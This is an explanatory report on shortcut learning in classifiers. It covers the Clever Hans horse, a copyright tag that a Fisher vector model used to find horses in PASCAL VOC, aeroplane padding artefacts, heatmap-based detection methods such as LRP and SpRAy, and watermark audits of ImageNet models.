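# Shortcut learning across domains: watermarks, image borders and the pattern they share with text shortcuts

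## What a shortcut is and what would show that a model uses one

Shortcut learning is a fault in which a machine learning model reaches right answers by using a cue that its designers never meant it to use. In a photograph, the cue might be the background, the border or a photographer's name in one corner. If the cue happens to go with one answer in the pictures that engineers collected, a model can score well by relying on it and then fail on pictures that lack it. Researchers have reported cases in image recognition, language processing, medical imaging, audio and robotics.

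### Training and testing a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "horse" or "aeroplane". Engineers build one by collecting examples, attaching the right answer (the label) to each, and running a training procedure. The procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, often millions of them, in small steps that bring its outputs closer to the labels. It receives only the examples and their labels, and nobody writes rules for what makes something a horse.

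To test a model, engineers hold back some of the collection before training, usually at random, and count how many of these unseen pictures the model labels correctly. This detects a model that has only memorised its training pictures, but not one that relies on a quirk found in both parts of the collection, and a random split almost guarantees that the parts share their quirks. If one photographer who signs his work took a fifth of the horse pictures, about a fifth of the horse pictures in the test will carry his signature. Statisticians call such test data "independent and identically distributed"; this report calls the test a same-source test. A shifted test uses data in which the link between cue and label is absent, weaker or reversed.

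In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on the usual tests but fails under harder conditions, such as those of real use. They classify decision rules by where they fail. Most possible rules do badly even on the training data. Some fit the training data but fail on held-back pictures from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. Shortcuts also pass the same-source test and fail only when conditions change. The intended rule uses the features the designers had in mind and keeps working under the changed conditions.

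In a toy demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: look at the shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or look at the position. All three do equally well on test images from the same source as the training images, so the test score can't show which rule the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network did no better than random guessing, because it had learned position.

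The training pictures don't favour shape over position, though people expect shape to be the answer. The paper acknowledges that the intended rule depends on who is looking, so calling something a shortcut always involves a judgement about what the task was supposed to be.

### The tag detector

Suppose a collection has 2,000 pictures, 100 of which show horses. Twenty of the horse pictures carry a small printed tag, and no other picture does. A rule that answers "horse" if there is a tag and "no horse" otherwise finds a fifth of the horses and raises no false alarms. A random split into halves puts about ten tagged horses among about fifty in each, and the rule still raises no false alarms. Over the whole collection, it labels 1,920 pictures correctly, or 96%, compared with 95% for never answering "horse".

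A real classifier would be unlikely to rely on the tag alone. Suppose another rule uses the animal's shape and finds 80 of the 100 horses, including 16 of the tagged ones. Adding the tag catches the 4 tagged horses that the shape rule missed, which raises the count to 84. An engineer who compares the two models on test images from the same source will prefer the one that uses the tag, and nothing in the results will count against that choice.

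On new pictures without tags, the mixed rule drops back to finding 80 horses in a hundred, as many as shape alone finds, while the pure tag detector finds none. If the same photographer sells signed pictures of cars, both rules will call the cars horses. This example is close to a real one. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a source tag on about a fifth of the horse images in a standard picture collection.

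### Spurious correlations, confounders and Clever Hans

The literature describes shortcuts with several overlapping terms. A spurious correlation, in the simplest sense, is an association between a cue and a label that holds in the collected data but not everywhere the model will be used. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) gives a definition of this type, in which the feature correlates with the label in the training data but not in the test data.

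*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024), a survey that tries to unify the vocabulary, instead defines spurious correlations by relevance. A task maps input features to a target y, and some of those features are relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A correlation c(a, y), measured from 0 to 1, is spurious whenever the feature a is not one of the relevant features, however strong the correlation is. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on a spurious correlation in the data.

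Their running example is a classifier that must separate waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds appear on water more often in the real world, so that correlation would remain even in a perfect sample. A photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is correlated with the label because of how the data was collected. Both the water background and the signature are spurious if the task is to judge the bird by its own features, but if the task were to judge it by its habitat, the background would be relevant and the plumage spurious.

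In causal analysis, "confounder" has the stricter meaning of a common cause. On Steinmann and colleagues' account, a bird's characteristics determine both where it lives and whether it counts as a waterbird, so the characteristics are the confounder and the water in the background is only correlated with the label. Many machine-learning papers call the water itself the confounder, but Steinmann and colleagues recommend against this.

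In the same scheme, Clever Hans behaviour is another name for a shortcut. The term comes from a horse named Hans, which Wilhelm von Osten, a German schoolteacher, exhibited in the early 1900s as an animal that could read, spell and do sums, tapping out its answers with a hoof. A commission of inquiry found no trickery. Oskar Pfungst's 1907 book on the case, *Clever Hans*, describes how he discovered that the horse relied on seeing the questioner. He held up cards with numerals, and Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 trials when nobody present did. Pfungst then put large blinders on the horse. Hans got 89% right when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. He wore the blinders both times, so discomfort could not explain the difference.

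The cue was a tiny upward jerk of the head that questioners made unknowingly when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst then made the movement on purpose. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and kept still until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14.

### Presence, use and harm

"The model has a shortcut problem" can mean that the data contain a cue, that the model uses it, or that using it does harm. Papers and press reports often shift from one of these claims to the next, but each claim needs its own evidence.

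We can tell whether a cue is present in the data by counting examples, without a model. A cue a is present if the label y is more or less likely when a appears: P(y | a) ≠ P(y). In the tag example, the chance of a horse is 5% overall and 100% given a tag.

A model doesn't necessarily use a shortcut that is present in its training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested which shortcuts models use on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of "contradiction" are nearly three times as high when the word "never" occurs, but that doesn't show whether a model trained on the pairs relies on the word. The researchers picked out ten surface patterns linked to a label, had a language model rewrite examples to remove the pattern but keep the logical relation, and measured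 whether the classifier's probability for the linked label fell. BERT, a language model from 2018, used nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, from 2019, used six. Neither used the pattern of "always" or "every" in one sentence with "never" or "no" in the other, even though the odds of its label were ten times as high when it occurred.

These models are old, and the particular cues they used are weak evidence about current models. But it does seem to be generally true that a cue can be present without a model using it. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained sound classifiers on clips in which the target always came with a second sound, such as applause with laughter. They found that the classifiers had learned four of the five pairings, but found no sign of the fifth, dogs with clocks. Whether a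 model uses a cue also depends on what *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls "availability", which is how readily a model picks up a feature, apart from how well the feature predicts the label.

Ravuru and Srivastava also searched RewardBench2, a 2025 collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, and found that apologetic refusals predicted the label in its safety portion with an odds ratio of 161. They had no model to test there, so the result shows only that the data contain a possible shortcut, not whether a model uses it.

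Harm is harder to define. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that people also use context, and counts a spurious feature as harmful when it is enough on its own to make a model predict a class whose object is not in the picture. *Beyond Distribution Shift* compares how hard the labels are for a given model to predict before and after an intervention that breaks their link with the cue. If the task gets harder, the cue was harmful for that model, though it may be benign for another. These definitions can disagree, and neither counts the mistakes a model makes in deployment. The mixed tag-and-shape rule above uses the tag, and would meet the *Spawrious* definition if a tag were pasted on an empty field, yet it is no less accurate on untagged pictures than a rule that uses shape alone. Whether it causes errors depends on the pictures it is used on, which can't be determined from the model or the training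 set.

### Kinds of evidence

Heatmaps are the most familiar kind. An attribution method takes one input and one of the model's outputs, say its score for "horse", and returns a number for each part of the input: how much that part contributed to the score. In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method of Lapuschkin and colleagues, the computation runs backwards through the model from the output to the pixels, and the pixel scores add up to the output:

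R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x)

Here x is the picture, d is the number of pixels in it, and f(x) is the model's score. Plotting the numbers as colours over the picture gives a heatmap.

Heatmaps can reveal a cue that nobody suspected beforehand. If there is a bright patch in the lower left corner, a person can check that corner and may find lettering there. But a heatmap only marks locations, so the person still has to work out why they matter to the model. A bright patch on an animal's body would look reassuring even if the model were responding to the texture of the coat and ignoring the shape. Each heatmap also covers a single picture, so reading them by eye is slow for a large collection. Heatmaps are evidence that a model uses a cue only to the extent that their scores track what the model computes, which has to be checked separately.

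In a cue intervention, the experimenter changes the input and checks whether the model's answer changes. Cutting the tag out of a horse picture tests whether the model needs the tag to recognise the horse, and pasting it onto a car tests whether the tag is enough to produce the wrong answer. Both tests are worth doing because a model using the mixed rule may still recognise a plainly visible horse without the tag, yet mislabel a car that has it. Interventions give the most direct evidence that a model uses a cue, but the experimenter must already have a cue in mind, and the edit must actually remove or add that cue without changing anything else. Pfungst's first blinders for Hans were too small, and in 39 of 108 tests he could not tell whether the horse had peeked. Hans got 72% of those right. Anyone who counted them as tests without sight, as von Osten did, would have concluded that Hans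 needed no visual signs.

Edits to text have a similar weakness, because a rewrite cannot hold every other property of a sentence fixed, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge. They checked 100 of their rewritten examples and found that 94 kept the correct label. When a rewrite removed several cues at once, the measured effect was only an upper limit for each. Removing a word that ought to matter, such as "not", raises a more basic problem. The right answer may well change, so a model may be correct to change its answer. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues for keeping such words in place and changing the rest of the sentence until the label differs.

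Partial-input baselines test whether a dataset contains shortcuts. The experimenter trains a new model on only part of the input, which should not be enough to do the task, such as questions about a film without the film itself. If the model scores well above chance, that is strong evidence that this part of the input contains cues to the answer. The result doesn't directly show whether a model given the whole input uses those cues. A poor score doesn't rule out a shortcut, because a weak baseline can miss a cue that a larger model would find.

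Shifted tests measure how much performance drops when the cue is missing, so they come closest to showing whether a shortcut does harm. But new data usually differ in other ways too. In an audio experiment by Bolaños and colleagues, a classifier for liquid sounds was trained on clips with a woman speaking. Its recall (the share of sounds correctly identified, averaged over target and non-target clips) fell from 0.85 to 0.58 on clips without speech. A classifier trained without speech scored 0.83 on both sets, so the fall seems to come from losing the cue. For birdsong with wind, recall fell from 0.89 to 0.71, but the classifier trained without wind also did worse on the windless clips, scoring 0.76 against 0.85 on clips with wind. Nearly half of the drop may therefore mean only that the windless clips were harder, though the margins of error are wide.

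Reversing the cue makes errors easier to interpret. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) does this for robots that act on camera images and written instructions. During training, one irrelevant visual cue accompanies task A and another accompanies task B; the test swaps them. The measure is the share of trials in which the robot attempts the task that the cue accompanied in training, instead of the instructed one. Trials in which the robot attempts the instructed task but performs it badly do not count toward this share.

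With planted shortcuts, the experimenter adds the cue to the training data and so knows in advance at least one cue the model might use. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) trained models on contaminated data and then checked whether the models had learned to use the cue. They took inputs that lacked the cue and that the model had not assigned to the cue's class, added the cue, and measured the probability the model then gave that class. They called a model normal if this probability stayed below 0.1 for every class and all three of their cues. The check is necessary because planting a cue does not guarantee that a model will use it, as the dogs and clocks show. Once a model is known to rely on the cue, a correct explanation of its answer on an input containing the cue must point only to the cue, so attribution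 methods can be tested on such inputs. Planting cues cannot show how often shortcuts arise in data that nobody tampered with, or whether natural shortcuts are as easy to spot as those an experimenter thinks of.

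## Case studies from heatmaps: the horse watermark and the aeroplane padding

For years, researchers compared image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs labelled for 20 kinds of object. About a fifth of its horse pictures happen to carry a copyright tag at the bottom or bottom left, and these come from the same horse-themed website. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, 2016; preprint December 2015) reported that one of two classifiers relied on this tag. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues re-examined both models with a method for sorting heatmaps and found that the other model had a shortcut too.

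### The two classifiers

The model that used the tag was a Fisher vector classifier, a design from before deep networks became the standard for image recognition. People designed most of its steps by hand, and only the last step learned from the labels.

The program shrinks the photograph to at most 480 pixels a side, converts it to greyscale and covers it with a grid of small, overlapping patches. For each patch, it computes a local descriptor, a list of 128 numbers describing the direction and strength of the edges in the patch, and compresses the list to 80 numbers.

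Next comes a mixture model, which serves as a vocabulary of typical patches. It treats the descriptors from all the training pictures as draws from 256 overlapping clouds, where cloud k has a weight πₖ, a centre μₖ and a spread σₖ. For a descriptor l, the program computes γₖ(l), the degree to which l belongs to cloud k, and records how far l lies from the centre:

Ψₖ(l) = (1/√πₖ) · γₖ(l) · (l − μₖ)/σₖ

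It also records the degree of membership and a similar term for the squared distance. The averages of these numbers over all patches form the Fisher vector. With 256 clouds and 80 numbers per descriptor, the vector has about 41,000 entries.

A plain average would discard the position of each patch, so the program computes a separate Fisher vector for each of eight image areas (the whole picture, three strips and four quarters) and joins them into one list of about 330,000 numbers. The bottom left quarter therefore has its own block of numbers, which the rest of the picture doesn't affect. Twenty linear classifiers, one for each kind of object, each multiply the numbers in the list by learned weights and add up the results. If the horse classifier's total is high enough, the answer is "horse".

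The other model was a deep neural network, which learns its visual features from data instead of computing them by a fixed procedure. It had already been trained to classify pictures from ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories. The researchers then fine-tuned it, meaning they continued its training on new pictures, in this case from the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC.

Both models were scored by average precision on the 2007 test pictures. For horses, the pictures are sorted by the model's "horse" score, highest first. Each picture that shows a horse is given the share of pictures up to that point that show one, and average precision is the mean of those shares. A model that ranks every horse picture first gets 100%. The Fisher vector classifier got 80.45% for horses and the deep network 81.60%. Across all 20 classes the gap was much wider, 59.99% against 72.12%, so horses looked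 like one of the Fisher vector classifier's best subjects.

### How the heatmaps were computed

Layer-wise relevance propagation works back through the model one layer at a time. Suppose that unit j has received relevance Rⱼ from the layer above. Each unit i in the layer below contributed some amount zᵢⱼ to the activity of unit j, usually its own activity times the weight of the connection. The basic rule hands the relevance back in proportion to those contributions:

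Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ′ zᵢ′ⱼ) · Rⱼ

For each unit j the fractions add up to 1, so the layer below receives exactly as much relevance as the layer above had:

Σᵢ Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ

This conservation rule, applied at every layer, is why the pixel scores add up to the model's output.

The basic rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a unit with relevance 6 has two inputs that contribute 3 and −1, the inputs receive relevance of 9 and −3. If they contribute 3 and −2.9, they receive 180 and −174. The total is still 6, but the heatmap shows intense colours for a modest effect.

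Lapuschkin and colleagues used different remedies for the two models. In the deep network, they divided twice the unit's relevance among the positive contributions and minus one times its relevance among the negative ones. Both pairs of inputs above would then receive 12 and −6, and conservation still holds. For the step from local descriptors to Fisher vectors, they increased the absolute value of the denominator by a constant. This keeps the scores from becoming extremely large, but the fractions no longer add up to 1, so conservation holds only approximately. They then spread each descriptor's relevance evenly over its patch, which is why the Fisher vector heatmaps look blurrier than the deep network's.

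Conservation alone doesn't make a heatmap correct, because many ways of dividing a score among pixels add up to the same total. In 2016, Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore tested the Fisher vector heatmaps by replacing image regions with random content, starting with the highest-scoring regions. The classifier's output fell faster than when they replaced regions in random order. This is some evidence that the heatmaps pick out regions the classifier uses, though random order is an easy baseline to beat.

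A bright region in a heatmap can also be less reliable than it looks. In *How Much Can I Trust You?*, Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020) computed heatmaps for many versions of an ImageNet network, each with a different random selection of units switched off. The standard heatmap for a picture of a castle gave positive relevance to a lamppost next to it. Across the versions, the lamppost sometimes counted for "castle" and sometimes against it, while the castle itself stayed relevant. Watermarks may be a particular problem, since a 2026 trial found that heatmaps highlight any watermark. A bright corner is therefore not enough to show that the classifier used the horse tag.

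### Cutting out the tag and pasting it on a car

On the tagged horse pictures, nearly all the relevance in the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap lay on the tag, while the deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider. When Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of a picture, the Fisher vector classifier stopped recognising the horse, but the deep network's answer and heatmap hardly changed.

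They also made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier correctly found no horse in it. When they pasted the tag into the corner and changed nothing else, the classifier found a horse. A meadow is a likely place for a horse, so this picture may already have been close to the threshold, and the tag might not have the same effect on a car in a garage.

These are demonstrations on single pictures. The researchers also compared the test set's horse pictures with and without the tag. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the deep network did about equally well on both. Together with the edits, this is good evidence that the Fisher vector classifier generally relied on the tag.

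In both the 2016 and the 2019 paper on the horse case, the deep neural network was the model that did not rely on the watermark, although people often retell the case as if it had.

The tag's importance is also easy to exaggerate because four fifths of the horse pictures don't have one. The classifier must have recognised many horses by other means, and removing every tag from the test pictures could make it miss at most another fifth of the horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the classifier will probably fail to detect horses in the real world, but the tag alone doesn't support that prediction. They also need the observation that many of the remaining pictures come from show-jumping events and that the classifier treats the hurdles as a sign of a horse. Finding out how well it detects horses in a field would require a test on pictures of that kind.

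### Why the two models differed

The tag was one of several cues outside the object that the Fisher vector classifier used. It recognised boats mainly by the water in the lower part of the picture. A boat in front of the water counted against the label "boat" because it covered some of the water. The classifier labelled a picture of a shipwreck on land "aeroplane", while the deep network used the outline of the wreck as evidence for "boat".

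To measure this habit, Lapuschkin and colleagues in 2016 used the boxes that PASCAL VOC supplies around each object. They divided the average positive relevance of the pixels outside the box by the average inside it:

μ = (average positive relevance outside the box) / (average positive relevance inside the box)

A high ratio means that the model draws heavily on the surroundings.

| Class | Fisher vector: average precision | Deep network: average precision | Fisher vector: μ | Deep network: μ |
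|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Aeroplane | 79.08% | 88.08% | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% | 0.25 | 0.13 |

A search for suspicious classes based on this ratio would find the boats but miss the horses, for which the Fisher vector classifier had a lower ratio than for birds, sofas or potted plants. The watermark covers few pixels and appears in a minority of the horse pictures, so it has little effect on an average over everything outside the bounding box.

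Lapuschkin and colleagues give several reasons for the difference between the models, including the Fisher vector model's division of the image into areas. Because the bottom left quarter has its own block of numbers, the linear classifier can put a large weight on lettering there without treating lettering elsewhere as a sign of a horse. Engineers use the division because it makes Fisher vector classifiers more accurate on standard tests, but it also makes it easy for them to learn a cue that always appears in the same place.

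Another reason is the training data. The Fisher vector classifier was trained only on PASCAL VOC 2007, which is small and not very varied. The deep network was first trained on ImageNet, which has categories such as "zebra" and "sorrel" (a type of horse), so it already had features that respond to the shape of a horse. Fine-tuning mostly had to connect those features to the new labels. Because the features were already a good signal for horses, the tag was less useful.

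The 2016 paper also points to image resolution when it discusses sheep. The Fisher vector classifier worked on larger pictures and relied on the texture of the wool. The deep network received smaller pictures, in which the texture is harder to see, and relied on the animal's outline. Small print in a corner would presumably also be harder to see in the smaller pictures.

These explanations are plausible, but the comparison can't separate them. The models differ in architecture, previous training and resolution. They also learned from different editions of PASCAL VOC, so part of the contrast could come from how often the tag appeared in each. To find out which factor matters, someone would have to change one at a time, for instance by retraining the Fisher vector classifier without the image areas.

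In 2016, the researchers concluded that deep networks base their decisions on the object and ignore its context. Their later work showed that they had overstated how much the networks rely on the object.

### Sorting heatmaps automatically

By 2019, the team had looked through deep network heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing anything wrong in the aeroplane heatmaps. A pattern that appears in only a small share of the heatmaps is easy to dismiss. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) groups the heatmaps first, so a person only has to look at a few examples from each group.

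The method first computes a heatmap for every test picture of one class. It then shrinks each heatmap to a 20 by 20 grid by adding up the relevance in each cell. This gives every picture, whatever its original shape, a list of 400 numbers showing roughly where the evidence was. The researchers got similar results with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.

Next, the method builds a graph by linking each heatmap to the k most similar ones, where k is the logarithm of the number of pictures. It sets wᵢⱼ = 1 if either of heatmaps i and j is among the other's k nearest neighbours, and wᵢⱼ = 0 otherwise. If the model uses the same evidence in the same place for every picture, the graph should be well connected. If it uses very different evidence for some pictures, their heatmaps should form a group with few links to the rest.

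To detect such groups, SpRAy computes the graph Laplacian:

L = D − W

W is the table of links, and D is a diagonal table that holds the number of links of each heatmap. If we assign a number xᵢ to each heatmap, then

xᵀLx = ½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²

This sum is zero only if linked heatmaps have the same number. In a connected graph, all the numbers must then be equal. If the graph has three separate pieces, each piece can have its own number, so there are three independent ways to get zero, and L has three eigenvalues equal to zero. (An eigenvalue is a factor by which a matrix stretches certain vectors.) In general, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate pieces.

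Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the extra eigenvalues are small instead of zero. SpRAy lists the eigenvalues in increasing order and looks for the eigengap, a sudden jump from one to the next. A jump after the fourth eigenvalue suggests four groups. The researchers used a normalised version of L, which lets them compare classes with different numbers of pictures. In a test on artificial data from four sources, the jump was clear when the sources overlapped slightly but disappeared when they overlapped a lot.

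A standard clustering procedure then assigns each heatmap to a group, and a person looks at examples. The researchers also plotted the heatmaps as points in two dimensions, with similar ones close together, but this step is optional.

For the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps, the eigenvalues jumped after the third and fourth. The heatmaps fell into groups in which the model relied on the horse and rider, on hurdles, on a tag in upright pictures, or on a tag in wide pictures. The deep network's heatmaps formed a single group. The photographs themselves also formed a single group, so grouping them would not have exposed the tag.

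The tag appears in two groups because SpRAy compares where the relevance lies, and a corner tag lands in different cells depending on the shape of the picture. This suggests that the method, in the form Lapuschkin and colleagues used, is well suited only to cues that stay in a fixed place, such as a tag or a border. A texture that can appear anywhere, or a misleading mark on the animal itself, would be much less likely to form its own group. A person also had to look at the groups to see that one of them was about a tag, although the paper describes the horse result as coming "without any human interaction".

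Comparing the two models' average precision would have led the investigation to classes such as birds, dogs and sheep, where the gaps were largest, rather than to horses, boats and aeroplanes, where they were smaller.

Splitting the test pictures by a suspected cue can also mislead. The deep network also did better on horse pictures with hurdles, possibly because of the horses' shape rather than the hurdles themselves. A horse photographed from the front in mid-jump makes a tall, narrow shape, and the network recognised all the horses in the group with the tallest and narrowest boxes. Its heatmaps marked the horses and the riders' knees, not the hurdles. This explanation seems broadly right to me, but it rests on the heatmaps. Cutting the hurdles out of the pictures would test it directly.

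### The padding around the aeroplanes

The researchers ranked the classes by how separated the deep network's heatmaps were. Aeroplanes came third, with unusually large gaps between the smallest eigenvalues. One small group of heatmaps showed relevance along the top and bottom edges of the picture, where there was no aeroplane.

The cue came from how Lapuschkin and colleagues prepared the photographs. The network accepts only square inputs, and most photographs are not square, so the team scaled each one to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the rest of the square by repeating the pixels at its edge. A photograph in the common 4:3 format becomes 256 by 192 pixels, which leaves a quarter of the square to fill with bands above and below. The team then cropped 227-by-227-pixel squares for the network, and the central crop still includes about half of each band.

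Repeating the edge pixels produces bands of coloured stripes for a street scene, but smooth blue bands for an aeroplane in a clear sky. The plain sky was already in the photograph, but the padding enlarged it and put it in the same place every time. These bands existed only in the prepared versions, so nobody would have found them by searching the original photographs for tags or other oddities.

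The context ratio did not reveal the problem either. The deep network's ratio for aeroplanes was 0.09, the lowest of all 20 classes, since most of the relevance lay on the aircraft. This probably helps explain why the team missed the problem when they read the heatmaps by eye, because a typical aeroplane heatmap looked right and only a small group showed the strong reaction to the borders.

To check the suspicion, the researchers made the test pictures square in other ways and measured how the network's "aeroplane" score changed. They mirrored the picture at its edges, cropped it to a square, or filled the bands with sky blue, a random single colour or random noise. On aeroplane pictures, every alternative lowered the average score. Noise lowered it most, and a random single colour lowered it less. Sky blue lowered it much less than a random colour did, and less than cropping. In two example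 pictures, sky blue gave a slightly higher score than the original padding. Filling the bands with noise removed the relevance at the borders but left the heatmap of the photograph itself almost unchanged.

Noise is so unlike an ordinary photograph that it might lower any score, and cropping might do so by removing part of the picture. The results on pictures without aeroplanes help to rule out these explanations, because bands of a suitable plain colour raised the "aeroplane" score there, while mirroring, cropping and noise lowered it. The effect was stronger in the roughly 3,800 wide pictures, which get bands at the top and bottom, than in the roughly 900 upright ones, which get them at the sides. This fits the heatmaps, where the top and bottom edges mattered most.

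There is strong evidence in both directions that the network used the padding, as there is for the horse tag. But the reported effects are average changes in the score, so we can't tell from them how many pictures were mislabelled. Lapuschkin and colleagues warn that a camera pointed at the sky might produce many false aeroplane detections. They also say that the network did not depend mainly on the border to recognise aeroplanes, so in most cases the padding probably added to a score that was already high because of the aircraft.

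### Another network that used the horse tag

The 2016 deep network ignored the horse watermark, but a later one responded to it. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020) studied anomaly detection, in which a model learns what normal examples look like and gives a high score to anything else. When they applied a deep network of this type to the PASCAL VOC horse images, it gave high scores to the watermark and low scores to other regions.

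Their heatmaps need less interpretation than those of layer-wise relevance propagation, because the network's output is itself a heatmap. For a picture X, the network produces a small grid of numbers φ(X), and the method converts each of them to

A(X) = √(φ(X)² + 1) − 1

The anomaly score is the sum of the entries in A(X), and each entry depends only on a limited region of the picture. A high value in the corner with the tag means that this region added to the score, so no separate procedure is needed to divide the score among regions. The result is therefore good evidence that a deep network can learn the tag, though the task differs from recognising horses among 20 kinds of object.

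The Fisher vector classifier and both deep networks are old, so we can infer little about current image models from the particular shortcuts they learned. The reasons a model might pick up a tag, such as a small training collection or a cue in a fixed position, depend less on the model's age.

### How common are such cues?

The horse and aeroplane cases can't show how often models take shortcuts. They come from one collection and two models, and the researchers looked most closely at classes whose heatmaps had already stood out. A study that finds a horse detector relying on a copyright notice is also more likely to become well known than one that finds nothing odd, so a count of famous cases would reflect what gets attention more than how common shortcuts are.

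An unremarkable result from SpRAy also doesn't show that a class is free of shortcuts. The method looks for groups of pictures that the model treats differently from the rest. If a model used the same unintended cue in every picture of a class, all the heatmaps might fall into one group, just as they would if it always used the object. The boat pictures come close to this case. The Fisher vector classifier relied on water in almost all of them, and their heatmaps separated into groups much less clearly than those of the horses.

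To estimate how common such cues are, researchers would need to choose a sample of classes and models before knowing what they would find, and apply a fixed rule for what counts as an unintended cue. They would also need larger collections than PASCAL VOC. ImageNet, from which the deep network learned useful features of horses, also contains watermarks, and *Mark My Words* (2023) describes a link between Chinese lettering and the class "carton".

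## Audits of large pretrained models: watermarks in ImageNet

Few engineers train an image classifier from scratch. They usually adapt a network already trained on ImageNet to their own task, so a shortcut in that network can end up in models for different purposes. ImageNet's million or so pictures come from the web, where watermarks are common, and there are too many to check by eye.

### Ranking a thousand classes

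Spectral Relevance Analysis, the method that grouped the horse heatmaps, requires a person to check each class's eigenvalues for a jump, which is manageable for 20 classes but not for 1,000. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2020), Anders, Weber and colleagues replaced this step with an automatically computed score and applied it to VGG16, a deep network from 2014.

The method starts from the same graph of similar heatmaps. Each eigenvector of the graph Laplacian assigns one number to every heatmap, and the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues assign similar numbers to heatmaps that share many links. Several of these eigenvectors together give each heatmap a list of coordinates, so that groups of heatmaps become clumps of points. A clustering procedure divides the points into groups, and Fisher discriminant analysis then compares the spread between the groups with the spread inside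 them:

S_between = Σₖ (μₖ − μ)(μₖ − μ)ᵀ

S_within = Σₖ Σᵢ (xᵢ − μₖ)(xᵢ − μₖ)ᵀ

Here xᵢ holds the coordinates of heatmap i, μₖ is the centre of group k, μ is the centre of all the heatmaps, and the inner sum runs over the heatmaps in group k. Suppose each heatmap has only one coordinate, and two groups lie at 0, 1, 2 and at 10, 11, 12. The spread between the groups is 25 + 25 = 50 and the spread within them is 4, so the ratio is 12.5. If the second group moves to 3, 4, 5, the ratio falls to about 1.1. The researchers repeated the calculation for several ways of dividing the heatmaps and averaged the results into one score per class, τ. A high τ means the network treats some pictures of the class very differently from the rest.

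To check the ranking, they looked through the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones, and judged whether each contained a suspicious artefact. The score predicted well which of the top 20 classes did, but it was hardly better than chance for the random and lowest-scoring classes. They acknowledge that these judgements were subjective.

The score can miss a cue that a network uses. The team trained a separate network for each handwritten digit, colouring a fifth of that digit's examples to plant a cue. The network trained with coloured eights often labelled other coloured digits as eights, yet its score was close to zero.

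### The artefacts

The laptop class stood out because it has a large group of near-identical pictures of the same computer, rendered from the same angle on a white background, with different patterns on the lid. In the garbage truck class, one group of heatmaps highlighted a watermark in the bottom left corner. Some mountain bike pictures have a distinctive grey border and a watermark. Many pictures of stoles, a kind of shawl, show them on mannequins, and the heatmaps highlighted the mannequins' heads.

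Some of the separate groups were not artefacts. Anders and colleagues also applied the method to the network's intermediate layers, where it can detect cues that change position or appearance. For swimming trunks, the two groups that contributed most to the score were ordinary pictures of swimming trunks. The third showed men's bare upper bodies, which the researchers counted as a shortcut, though others might consider a bare chest reasonable context.

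These findings all rest on inspecting heatmaps. To test several of the artefacts further, the team fine-tuned VGG16 on 100 of the classes and compared its accuracy on the original validation pictures with its accuracy on copies with the artefact added.

Accuracy collapsed when every picture carried the cutting pattern from the jigsaw puzzle class. But that pattern is hard to call a shortcut, because the cuts make a picture a jigsaw puzzle, and in many of the training pictures nothing else identifies the class. Chinese lettering from the carton class also clearly lowered accuracy. The garbage truck watermark had only a slight effect, which surprised the researchers because the heatmaps had marked it so clearly.

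The network may still respond to the truck watermark even if the drop is small. The mark could raise the "garbage truck" score in every picture and still leave a picture of a dog far from being labelled a truck. A small drop also shows that a conspicuous patch in a heatmap is a poor guide to how many mistakes a cue will cause.

### Cartons and Chinese lettering

Many carton pictures in the ImageNet training set have Chinese characters printed across the middle. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) reports that the characters name carton factories or people to contact there. The pictures seem to be advertisements, so the link between the characters and cartons probably exists on the web too and isn't an accident of how ImageNet's makers chose pictures.

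Heatmaps are hard to interpret for this class because the lettering lies on top of the carton, so a bright patch in the middle could mean that the network is using either one. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason earlier work overlooked the cue, although Anders and colleagues had identified it two years before.

None of the carton pictures in the validation set has the lettering, so for this class the standard test happens to be a shifted test. ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, recognises 48% of the cartons, compared with 76% of all validation pictures. The gap is a hint that the network relies on the lettering, but cartons might simply be hard to recognise, and a low score in one class out of 1,000 is easy to overlook.

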